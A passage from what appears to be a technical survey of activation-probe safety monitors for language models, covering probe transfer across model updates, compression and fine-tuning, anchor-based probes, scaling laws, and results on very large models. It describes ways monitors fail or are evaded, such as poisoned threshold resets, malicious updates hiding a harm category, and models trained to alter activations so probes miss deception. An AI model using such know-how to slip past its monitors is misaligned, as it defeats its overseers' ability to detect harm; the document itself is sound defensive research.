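The reset also depends on the prompts being harmless. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold is near the tenth-highest score. When Shire and Kim included ten harmful prompts chosen for their high scores, the threshold rose above the score of every harmless prompt, and the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

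### Does this conflict with the result on distilled models?

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, concludes that a probe trained on a base model can be reused on models trained from it. The study used four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and two models trained from each: the developer's chat model and a distilled model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its reasoning model R1.

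Tsatsos trained each probe on XSTest, whose 450 prompts use similar alarming words in safe and unsafe requests. He also measured the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one in each model. This direction had rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors, but the AUROC of the unchanged probe moved by only −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from OR-Bench, another benchmark, it moved by −0.015 to +0.053.

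A calculation shows why a large angle can do so little harm. If the two classes form equal round clouds and the only change is a rotation by θ, the probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the distance between them. At 30° it keeps 87%, which lowers AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.89 for classes that were two standard deviations apart. The distilled models did better, keeping 88% to 98% of the separation, perhaps because part of the rotation was in directions the probe ignores.

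The successors' activations were also slightly easier to separate than the base models', which hides part of the loss from transferring the probes. Probes trained directly on the distilled models beat the transferred ones by 0.006 to 0.033.

These results are consistent with those of Shire and Kim, who judged reuse by alarms at a fixed threshold rather than by ranking. Both studies tested the update from Llama 3.1 8B to its chat version and found that AUROC rose slightly, but Shire and Kim also found that the false positive rate doubled. Tsatsos saw signs of the same problem. At the default threshold, a probability of 0.5, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. That threshold wasn't set for a particular false positive rate, so these figures don't show how far a threshold set for a 1% rate would have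 moved.

An AUROC check is a poor way to find threshold failures. Across 156 combinations of update and layer in their first group, Shire and Kim found that an AUROC check caught 2% of the cases in which the false positive rate had doubled or halved. Counting how many stored harmless prompts passed the old threshold caught 94% of them, but wrongly flagged 11% of the other cases.

### Compression and fine-tuning

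Compression usually means quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) compared quantisation with fine-tuning on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes read the last token of the prompt and targeted harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse.

Quantising models to 8 or 4 bits hardly affected how well the probes ranked examples. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of 840 combinations of model, target, method, layer and training run, and never fell below 0.70. After fine-tuning with LoRA adapters, it fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of combinations and ended below 0.70 in 14%. With QLoRA, which trains the adapters on top of a 4-bit model, it fell by at least 0.05 in 54%. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, perhaps because some of the fine-tuning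 taught the models to remove such information.

Duan doesn't report how many false alarms the old thresholds raised, so the good result for quantisation applies only to ranking. Shire and Kim describe a study under review in which a probe flagged fewer prompts at its old threshold after pruning, another form of compression, set half the model's weights to zero. That study also found that a probe can keep its AUROC on a compressed model that no longer refuses harmful requests.

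Some researchers compare a direction before and after compression and report the cosine similarity. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) points out that two estimates of the same direction differ by chance even when the model hasn't changed. A similarity of 0.996 is hard to interpret without knowing the similarity between estimates from two samples of the original model.

Shire and Kim's own fine-tunes lowered AUROC by a median of 0.009, compared with 0.037 for Duan's. Shire and Kim can't explain the difference, but it may be because they averaged activations over the whole prompt and used the best layer, while Duan read a single token and counted six layers equally.

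Even where ranking fell, the updated models' activations usually still contained the information the probes needed. Duan retrained probes on the updated models and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Realignment, which needs no labels, repaired all 111 stale cases in a targeted test, but the test counted a case as repaired if it recovered half the loss or if its AUROC rose above 0.70. Realignment doesn't reliably restore the false positive rate, so the operator would still have to reset the threshold afterwards.

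Resetting the threshold cannot fix a probe that ranks examples badly. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) kept a probe's weights fixed after fine-tuning attacks and found AUROCs of 0.824 to 0.942. The lowest was only slightly better than the 0.813 of a classifier that used only the words.

### Relative representations

Bakker and Louizos tried to build probes that do not depend on one model's coordinates. They describe each text by its similarity to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. For a text x and anchors a₁ to aₖ, the probe's inputs are the k angles

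rᵢ(x) = arccos( g(x)·g(aᵢ) / (|g(x)| |g(aᵢ)|) ).

Here g(x) joins the activations from every layer into one long vector, and |g(x)| is its norm. With the same 300 anchors, two models of different widths and depths each give a list of 300 angles, so a linear probe trained on one model's list can be used on the other's.

Suppose that in two dimensions the anchors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a text's activation is (1.73, 1), which lies 30° from the first anchor and 60° from the second. If an update rotates all three vectors together or doubles their lengths, the angles stay the same. But a shift changes them, and adding (1, 0) to all three vectors makes the angles about 20° and 25°.

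To use the probe on a new model, the operator runs the anchors through that model once, without labels. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on several source models and chose the one that worked best on the other source models. The table compares the chosen probe's AUROC on new models with that of probes trained directly on those models. SciQ contains science questions, and MMLU contains exam questions.

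| Target | Ordinary probe, trained on the new model | Anchor probe, trained on the new model | Anchor probe, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Correct option, MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct option, SciQ | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| Unsafe exchange, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe exchange, ToxicChat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
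| Correct solution, MATH | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

Transferred probes scored almost the same as ordinary probes on two sets of questions and on mathematics, but 0.05 to 0.10 lower on the safety data. Recall at a 10% false positive rate fell by more. A probe also transferred well from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion, scoring 0.948 on MMLU, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model.

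Transfer sometimes fails completely. On mathematics, transferred probes scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model reached about 0.785. GPT-OSS-20B was the only mixture-of-experts model in that test, but it differs from the others in too many ways to attribute the failure to its architecture. On BeaverTails, transfer to the same model gave 0.575, with a very wide margin of error because few of its answers were unsafe. An operator needs some labelled examples from the new model to detect such failures.

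Relative representations also take more computation than an ordinary probe. On Llama-3.1-8B, comparing one token with 600 anchors across all 32 layers takes about 157 million operations, or 1% of the computation needed to run the model on that token. For a new version of the same model, resetting the threshold on an ordinary probe is simpler. Relative representations are more useful for moving a probe to an unrelated model before anyone has labelled data for it.

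### What to do after each update

An operator can complete all of these steps before releasing the new model. They are worth doing after any fine-tuning or new version, but after quantisation alone, the first two are usually enough.

1. Rerun a fixed test set. Score the same labelled examples on the old and new models, and record AUROC, along with recall and the false positive rate at the old threshold. Check recall separately for each kind of harm. In one of Shire and Kim's experiments, a malicious update hid one category from the probe in three of five attempts, without setting off their checks on AUROC and the estimated false positive rate. If the probe reads answers, include new ones written by the updated model. In a small comparison by Duan, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes on answers and 0.030 for probes on prompts.
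2. Reset the threshold on fresh harmless traffic. Use the new model's chat format and the kind of traffic the probe will monitor. Someone should read the highest-scoring examples before they count as harmless, because those few determine the threshold. Then measure the false positive rate on a separate sample, large enough for the confidence interval to exclude rates the operator can't accept.
3. Retrain if ranking has fallen. Compare recall at the new threshold with recall on the old model at the same false positive rate. If it has dropped by more than chance would explain, collect activations from the new model and fit the probe again, then repeat the second step. The builder can reuse labels that depend only on the text, but labels about the model's own conduct need new runs.

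## How accuracy changes with model size, and what is known of the largest models

An operator who adopts a new model has to train a probe for it without knowing how many labelled examples the probe will need or how accurate it will become. Both are hardest to predict for the largest open-weight models, which have over a trillion parameters, because nearly all the accuracy figures given so far for open-weight models come from models with fewer than 100 billion. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) looked for scaling laws, formulas that predict a probe's error from the size of the monitored model and the number of labelled examples. Developers use similar formulas to plan the training of language models.

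### Six datasets with a million labels each

On many public safety datasets, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect after 32 labels, which left no improvement to measure. On others, the probe was still improving when the labels ran out. Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets of minimal pairs, each with at least a million training examples and a separate test set of 36,000.

| Dataset | What the two examples share | What differs |
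|---|---|---|
| Truth | A short factual statement, such as where someone served | The answer, which is true in one and false in the other |
| Sycophancy | A user's claim, and an assistant that agrees with it | Whether the claim is true |
| Policy violation | A piece of content | The policy clause, which the content breaks in one and not in the other |
| General harm | Most of the words of a request | A few words, such as real banknotes or stage money |
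| Jailbreak | A wrapper that pushes the model to comply, such as a role-play persona | The request inside it, harmful or harmless |
| Prompt injection | An email, web page or tool output that an agent reads | The request hidden inside it, harmful or harmless |

None of these labels records what the monitored model would do. In the sycophancy set, the assistant agrees with the user in every example, in a reply the researchers fixed in advance, so the probe only has to recognise a false claim. In the jailbreak and prompt-injection sets, the assistant always gives the same refusal, so the probe has to detect the harm in the request.

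Wu and Wei trained two kinds of probe on each of 20 base models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each kind at ten label counts, from 32 to a million, with three seeds per count. The first kind is a logistic regression that reads one layer at the last token of the prompt. The second is the design from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, which reads every layer at every token and scores a text by its highest smoothed token score.

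### The size law

The error in these laws is

E = 1 − AUROC,

the chance that a random positive example scores below a random negative one. With a million labels, the all-layer probe's error on the truth dataset fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 on the largest. When both axes of the graph are logarithmic, the seven points lie close to a straight line, which means that error follows a power law:

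E(N) = A·N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters in billions. A, here 0.15, is the predicted error for a model with one billion parameters, and α, here 0.22, sets how fast the error falls as N grows. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the formula gives 0.15 × 72^(−0.22) = 0.059, close to the measured 0.056. Doubling the model's size multiplies the predicted error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86, so halving the error requires a model about 23 times as large.

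Straight lines also fit the results for the other four families, but with different slopes. The table gives the factor by which each doubling of model size multiplies the error on the truth dataset.

| Family | Models | All-layer probe | Last-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4, from 0.8 to 9 billion | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 4 | 4, up to 31 billion | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7, from 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.86 | 0.82 |
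| OLMo 3 | 2, of 7 and 32 billion | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Ministral 3 | 3, from 3 to 14 billion | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The evidence for a power law comes mainly from Qwen2.5. The OLMo result doesn't test the law, because a line can be drawn through any two points, and three points are not a much better test.

One likely reason for the improvement is that larger models have learned more facts. If a model has never learned where an obscure soldier served, no probe can recognise a false statement about it. Measurements during training fit this explanation. On OLMo 3 7B, the last-token probe's error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.111 in the released model, with no change in the number of parameters. The size term in the formula may therefore partly reflect how much a model has learned, and probes on a large but poorly trained model could be less accurate than the formula predicts.

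A larger model also has wider activations and usually more layers, so the probe has more numbers to work with. Wu and Wei compared three pairs of models that differ in size but have the same number of layers. The larger model's error was lower by as much as the law predicted, so extra layers are not the main cause of the improvement. The models in each pair could still differ in width, so the comparison does not rule out width as a cause. Increasing the probe's capacity with a hidden layer of 256 units did not help, changing AUROC by an average of only −0.001 across 13 models.

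### The label law

With few labels, every probe is close to guessing, where the error is 0.5. As labels accumulate, the error falls towards E(N), its floor for that model. For the all-layer probe, Wu and Wei describe the fall with

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N),

where D is the number of labels and B is 3,400 for truth on Qwen2.5. The last fraction is the part of the distance to the floor that the probe has yet to cover. It equals 1 with no labels and approaches 0 as labels are added.

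For example, the 7B model has 7.62 billion parameters, so √N is 2.76 and its error floor is 0.15 × 7.62^(−0.22) = 0.096. With 10,000 labels, the fraction is 3,400 / (3,400 + 10,000 × 2.76) = 0.11, and the predicted error is 0.096 + 0.404 × 0.11 = 0.14.

The probe covers half the distance when the number of labels, D, equals B/√N. This is about 4,900 labels for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 400 for the largest, so a probe on a larger model needs fewer labels even though it has more weights to fit. On the measured curves, the counts were 8,200 and 240, a bigger difference than the formula gives.

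The formula's predictions typically differed from the measurements by 0.030, but some were much further off. At 4,700 labels, it predicts an error of 0.12 for the 32-billion-parameter model, whose measured error was still 0.20. The square root of N (an exponent of 0.5) is also a rough choice. When the researchers fitted the exponent separately in each family, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.64. They kept the square root because it predicted unseen results about as well as a free exponent did.

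The number of labels a builder needs depends heavily on the task. The table shows how many labels the all-layer probe needed to reach an error of 0.10, which is an AUROC of 0.90.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | Error multiplied by, per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 920 | 120 | 0.75 |
| Sycophancy | 3,000 | 780 | 0.75 |
| Prompt injection | 8,200 | 1,300 | 0.88 |
| Truth | not reached | 2,900 | 0.86 |
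| Jailbreak | not reached | 20,000 | 0.87 |
| Policy violation | 220,000 | 88,000 | 0.89 |

The policy dataset resembles the crossed rules and scenarios in the compliance audit, where the best probe reached an AUROC of only 0.670. The probes here did better, with an error of 0.20 on the 7B model after 2,600 labels. They had far more training examples, and the task may also be easier, because deciding whether a message falls under "violence" or "privacy" takes less reasoning than deciding whether 400 days exceeds a limit of 90.

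### More labels or a larger model

Wu and Wei use the two laws to choose between collecting more labels and moving to a larger model. In their example, a team has trained all-layer probes for truth on the four Qwen2.5 models up to 7B, with up to 10,000 labels each, and wants an error of 0.13. The laws, fitted on those results alone, predict that 7B needs 14,900 labels and 14B needs 7,230. The cost of an option is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of labels, which measures the computation needed to run the training examples through the model:

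- 7B: 7.62 × 14,900 = about 113,000
- 14B: 14.77 × 7,230 = about 107,000

The laws predict a lower cost for the 14B model than for the 7B model, but only by 6%. The measurements confirm that the 14B model was cheaper, and by a wider margin than predicted, because the prediction for the 7B model was too optimistic. The measured error on the 7B model did not fall even to 0.15 until about 16,000 labels.

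This cost excludes labelling and serving, which are both larger expenses. The 14B model needs half as many labelled examples, so including the labellers' pay would favour it further. But serving a model twice the size to every user is more expensive, and that would usually matter much more than the saving on labels. Operators rarely choose a model for its probe, so the calculation is more useful to someone choosing a separate model to read the text.

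The laws correctly identified the cheaper option in 33 of 45 such decisions (73%). The best simple alternative, moving to a larger model once extra labels stop helping, was right in 26. In all 45, both options reached the target and one cost at least twice as much as the other, so the results are weak evidence about close decisions like the one above.

### Where the two probe designs cross

The all-layer probe learns more slowly than the last-token probe but ends up more accurate. Scaling laws fitted on Qwen2.5 models up to 14B predicted that the two probes would reach the same error on the truth dataset at 9,300 labels on the 32B model. The measured curves crossed at 9,100.

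Using the laws to select a design gave the better one, or one within 0.005 of it, in 82% of 200 randomly chosen combinations of model and label count. A fixed rule of using the last-token probe below 10,000 labels and the all-layer probe above did so in 68%. When the design selected using the laws was wrong, the extra error averaged 0.006.

The choice between the last-token probe and the all-layer probe matters most when labels are scarce. The last-token probe's AUROC was 0.28 higher with 32 labels on the 72-billion-parameter model, but with a million labels the all-layer probe led by less than 0.005 on both of the largest models. An operator with a few hundred labels for a very large model should probably start with the simpler last-token probe if the aim is to check prompts.

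At every Qwen2.5 size, the best layer for the last-token probe was between 64% and 80% of the way through the model, which narrows the range of layers to search when probing a larger model for the same target. For some other targets, the best layer has been well outside that range.

### How good the predictions were

The main test was to fit the laws on a family's smaller models and predict the error of the next size up. With the largest number of labels, 72% of the size law's 72 predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error, and 97% were within 0.05. Extending a straight line through the two largest known models came within 0.02 in 54% of cases.

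A margin of 0.02 is generous when errors are this small. If the predicted error is 0.056, the real value can be anywhere from 0.036 to 0.076, a twofold range. Neighbouring models also tend to have similar errors, so assuming no change can look accurate. Wu and Wei tested for this by counting predictions within 25% of the measured error. The law's predictions were that close in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for the assumption of no change. For predictions of the whole learning curve, including small numbers of labels, the share within 0.02 fell to 47%.

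Using only the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, the size law predicted the error on the 72-billion-parameter model to within 0.02 for 8 of 11 combinations of probe and task. Assuming that error stays the same as size changes was that accurate for 2 of the 11. The 72-billion model is 24 times the size of the largest of the three, so the law can predict error on much larger models within one family, where the developer built every model in much the same way.

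### Mixture-of-experts and chat models

Most of the largest open-weight models are mixtures of experts, so the choice of parameter count in the formula matters. Wu and Wei tested five such models on the truth dataset with the last-token probe and a million labels. Two of the five belong to families that also include dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, so Wu and Wei could compare each with its family's line.

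| Model | Total and active parameters | Error if total size counts | Measured error | Error if active size counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 35 and 3 billion | 0.028 | 0.044 | 0.089 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 26 and 4 billion | 0.056 | 0.071 | 0.131 |

Both results fall between the two predictions, closer to the one for total size. Going by each family's line, the Qwen model performs like a dense model of about 13 billion parameters and the Gemma model like one of about 15 billion. The Qwen line comes from dense models of at most 9 billion, so its prediction for 35 billion is an extrapolation. If the line overestimates accuracy at that size, the Qwen mixture-of-experts model performs more like a dense model of its total size than the table suggests.

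The other three, Kimi Linear with 48 billion parameters and two Nemotron models with 30 billion each, had errors of 0.092, 0.058 and 0.070. All three use about 3 billion parameters per token. The study includes no dense models from the same families, so it is unclear whether these errors are high or low for the models' size.

The laws describe base models, but operators normally monitor chat models. Chat training seems to help the probe on the truth dataset. With 100,000 labels, the last-token probe's error on the chat versions of Qwen2.5 was 0.60 to 0.87 times its error on the base versions, at every size. On OLMo 3, nearly all of the gain appeared after the first stage of chat training. However, on two newer Qwen chat models with 27 billion parameters, the probe did slightly worse than the base models' line predicted, by 0.005. Nobody has fitted the laws to chat models on the other five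 tasks.

### Extending the law to trillions of parameters

For a model with a trillion parameters, the Qwen2.5 law for truth gives

0.15 × 1,000^(−0.22) = 0.033.

Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to the Kimi blog of its developer, Moonshot AI, would have an error of about 0.026. The two predicted errors correspond to AUROCs of 0.967 and 0.974. Both are extrapolations, to models 14 and 39 times as large as any in the data, and several things could make them wrong.

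The slope is uncertain even for Qwen2.5. Its standard error is 0.02, and changing the slope by two standard errors in either direction gives estimates between 0.027 and 0.040 at a trillion parameters. A different model family could fall outside this range. Starting from the 0.056 measured at 72 billion parameters, the Ministral slope would give 0.043 and the Qwen3.5 slope would give 0.020.

Counting every parameter of a mixture-of-experts model also makes the predicted error too low. The Qwen and Gemma models behaved like dense models whose sizes fell between the number of parameters used at a time and the total. If the same relative position holds for a trillion-parameter model that uses 32 billion at a time, it would behave like a dense model of roughly 260 to 380 billion parameters, and the predicted error would rise from 0.033 to between 0.041 and 0.044. This correction is rough because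 it takes the relative position from two small models and a different probe.

*Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes Kimi K3 as essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, which makes Kimi Linear a closer relative than Qwen2.5. The last-token probe had an error of 0.092 on Kimi Linear, worse than the 0.072 on OLMo 3 32B, even though Kimi Linear is larger in total size. Kimi K3 has about 58 times as many parameters as Kimi Linear. If error fell with size as fast as in the Qwen3.5 family, the probe would have an error of 0.013 on Kimi K3. If it fell as slowly as in Ministral 3, the error would be 0.072, which is worse than the error measured on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The law therefore cannot yet be used to predict whether a probe would do better on Kimi K3 than on that Qwen model.

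Size may also matter less than the kind of text the probe is used on. Under Wu and Wei's laws, going from 72 billion parameters to a trillion should lower the error by 0.023. When McKenzie and colleagues moved their high-stakes probe on Llama-3.3-70B from synthetic test data to outside datasets, its error rose from under 0.01 to 0.084. Wu and Wei made their training and test examples with the same recipes, so their laws do not predict how well a probe will transfer to live traffic.

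Another gap is that the truth examples are short statements, whereas Kimi K3 accepts up to a million tokens. Several probe designs failed on texts of that length on Gemini.

Even probes with the extrapolated AUROCs would miss many cases at a strict threshold. If the scores of positive and negative examples formed two bell curves of equal width, an error of 0.056 would mean a recall of 47% at a false positive rate of 1%. An error of 0.033 would raise recall to 61%, and 0.026 would raise it to 66%. Recall on real scores can be higher or lower. Wu and Wei found that formulas of the same shape also fit the share of cases missed at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1%. Harm is so rare in live traffic that, at a false positive rate of 1%, false alarms would still far outnumber true ones.

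Goodfire's researchers also expect probes to work better on larger models. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, quotes Thomas Fel as saying that the larger the model, "the cleaner the representation" of a concept. Fel was discussing a training method that uses probe scores to discourage models from cheating. Goodfire, which sells this kind of work, had tested the method only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems, so the claim about larger ones was an untested prediction. The scaling results support it for short texts of a familiar kind. Kumar's deception probes did worse on larger Gemma models, but mostly because of the choice of layer.

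### What researchers have measured above 100 billion parameters

Direct measurements on open-weight models of this size are scarce. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed, and reports results for probes trained on DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b, with about 120 billion. The probes were trained to predict which of four options the model would finally choose on a multiple-choice question, so the results do not measure how well a probe detects harm or deception.

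The researchers collected activations from every layer while the models reasoned about exam questions from MMLU-Redux. They trained one attention probe per layer on openings of the reasoning, cut at random lengths, so that the probe could make a prediction at any point. They tested the probes on 528 other MMLU-Redux questions and on 157 from GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of graduate-level science questions, which they had not used in training.

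Ordinary linear probes, which read a single token, did little better than guessing at any layer. Boppana and colleagues suggest that no single token consistently carries the answer through a long chain of thought, because the model updates its answer at particular points. The attention probes, which could give those points more weight, succeeded. Similarly, in the earlier work on smaller reasoning models, probes that read only the last token did much worse than probes that pooled over the text.

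The probes were compared with two other methods. One was forced answering, which cut off the reasoning and made the model choose an answer at once. The other was a text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the reasoning so far and reported which answer the model had settled on, if any.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer predicted the final choice far earlier than the text monitor did. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together. To put a number on this, the researchers measured how differently the accuracy of the probe and the text monitor grew as the reasoning went on, where 0 means that they grew at the same rate:

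| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Reasoning on easy questions has been described as performative, meaning that the model keeps writing out steps after its answer is effectively decided. Ending the reasoning once a probe was confident of the answer cut the number of tokens by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

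The gap between the probe and the text monitor does not prove that the answer was hidden from a reader, because the researchers wrote the monitor's instructions to keep it from solving the question itself. Otherwise, Gemini could probably have answered many of the easy questions and so guessed DeepSeek-R1's choice. A probe can succeed in a similar way, by reading off the answer the model is already most likely to give just after seeing the question. Forcing the model to answer early also revealed this information without a probe, though it took some extra computation.

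The study also compared DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, with four smaller models trained on its output. The probe could predict the answer earliest on DeepSeek-R1 and latest on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but results for the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters were similar. This improvement with size is less regular than the scaling laws describe, though the measure is different and the smaller models are not simply scaled-down versions of DeepSeek-R1.

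Other work at this scale has mostly dealt with engineering. Goodfire collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, and the UK AI Security Institute's tool ran lie-detection probes on Kimi K2.5 in a few minutes. Both results show that reading activations from a trillion-parameter model is practical, but they don't establish whether a safety probe on those activations is accurate. Outsiders cannot use Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's results on closed models to plot error against model size.

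None of the studies described so far reports a safety probe result on an open-weight model above 100 billion parameters that an independent group has repeated. None follows such a model through a long agent session, with hundreds of tool calls and a growing context, or measures recall on deception that arose without a researcher asking for it. Models can also be trained to alter their activations so that probes miss the behavior they are meant to detect, and a good score on an ordinary test set would not rule this out.

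The main obstacle to running these tests is now obtaining sessions with trustworthy labels. The weights are public, the collection tools exist, and a well-funded laboratory could afford the several GPU nodes needed for a few days, though they are expensive. Based on the scaling laws, a few thousand labeled sessions might be enough to train a useful probe for truth or harmful requests on a very large model. For naturally occurring deception, researchers would first have to find examples and agree on what counts as one.
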